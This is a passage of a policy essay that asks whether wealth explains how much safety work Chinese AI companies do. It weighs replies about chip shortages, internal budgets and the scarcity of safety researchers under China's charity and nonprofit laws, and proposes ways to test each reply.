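Western companies follow a similar pattern. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both capability and safety, and most of the reported safety gap between American and Chinese developers disappears without those two. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to trick into giving harmful answers. Google's Gemini was easier to trick, although Google is far richer than either company, and Chinese models were easier still.

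Moonshot fits the capability explanation worst. Its K3 model was one of the most capable in China, but Moonshot released the weights in July without delaying for safety, and waited until the next version to limit hacking. Zhipu did much the same with GLM-5.2 in June. A capable model seems to give a company a reason to act, but the company may need to see a problem or hear from the government before it acts.

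Nearness to the frontier also depends partly on money, because capable models are expensive to train. If richer companies build more dangerous models and are more careful as a result, they will do more safety work even if every company could afford it. To separate this explanation from a direct effect of money, you would need a rich company with a weak model or a poor company with a strong one. Zhipu was close to the second case in June 2026, and it released GLM-5.2 without a delay, which is slight evidence for a direct effect of money.

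### What a defender of the hypothesis could reply

A defender could say that the giants lack the resource that matters, because they can't buy enough chips. Lawfare reports that nearly every AI researcher its writers met in China made this complaint. Inferential Gap argues that some safety work, such as large-scale testing and monitoring a model in use, needs a lot of compute.

But a shortage of chips can't explain why a company skips the cheap work too. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without even a model card.

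A second explanation is that a parent company's cash may never reach the people who build its models. This could be true at Baidu, but it is less convincing at Tencent, which is willing to lose a lot of money on its AI products. An outsider could test it by finding out whether the model team asked for safety money and the parent company refused. If Tencent's model team has billions and spends almost none of it on safety, the low spending reflects the team's own priorities.

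The third reply is that China has too few trained safety researchers because almost nobody funds independent work. ChinaTalk explains why funding is scarce. China has 539 billionaires, so one or two donors could pay for a large field. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, mostly for established causes such as health and education, compared with $557 billion in the United States. The 2016 Charity Law also puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which discourages donors from supporting groups with their own political agenda.

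Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A second law from 2016 requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80 to 90 percent of their money abroad to raising that share at home. By contrast, ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety.

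State institutions do some safety work, but the largest ones have other main jobs, such as advising ministries or building models. China's counterpart to the British AI Security Institute has no budget or staff of its own. It was launched in February 2025 as a network of people who already work at places such as Tsinghua. China also has few places like the small nonprofits in London and San Francisco, where a young researcher can spend years on an idea that no company or government cares about yet. As a result, Chinese companies have fewer experienced people to hire and fewer outside critics.

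This is a good explanation for why China as a whole does less safety work. It doesn't support the claim about companies, because a rich company could help solve the problem. Companies supplied 77 percent of Chinese charitable giving in 2023, or about $16 billion. One thousandth of that would give university safety groups $16 million a year. The richer companies can also recruit abroad, as ByteDance is doing.

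| Reply | How to test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Even rich companies lack chips | Compare cheap safety work with work that needs many chips | The company skips the cheap work too |
| The parent's cash doesn't reach the model team | Compare safety spending with the model team's own budget | A well-funded team spends almost nothing on safety |
| There are too few safety researchers | Track how many safety jobs companies advertise and how long they take to fill | Companies advertise few jobs, or fill them quickly |

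Each reply is reasonable alone, but a defender who switches between them could protect the hypothesis from any evidence. If a rich company does no safety work, the defender can blame a shortage of chips. If the company has enough chips, the defender can blame a small internal budget, and if the budget is large, a lack of researchers. The same problem arises if "rich enough" always means richer than the company is now, or if the defender can always say that a company that publishes nothing might be doing excellent work in private.

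The hypothesis is also impossible to disprove if every refusal to spend money counts as a lack of money. A company that could pay $1 million for tests but prefers to spend it on advertising has a different priority, even if its managers say the safety budget is tight. For a fair prediction, a defender of the hypothesis would have to say in advance how much money, how many chips and how many available researchers should be enough. ByteDance is a good test case because it has money, has promised its safety team computing power, and is recruiting worldwide. If its next flagship models come out without dangerous-capability results, none of the three replies will explain that well.
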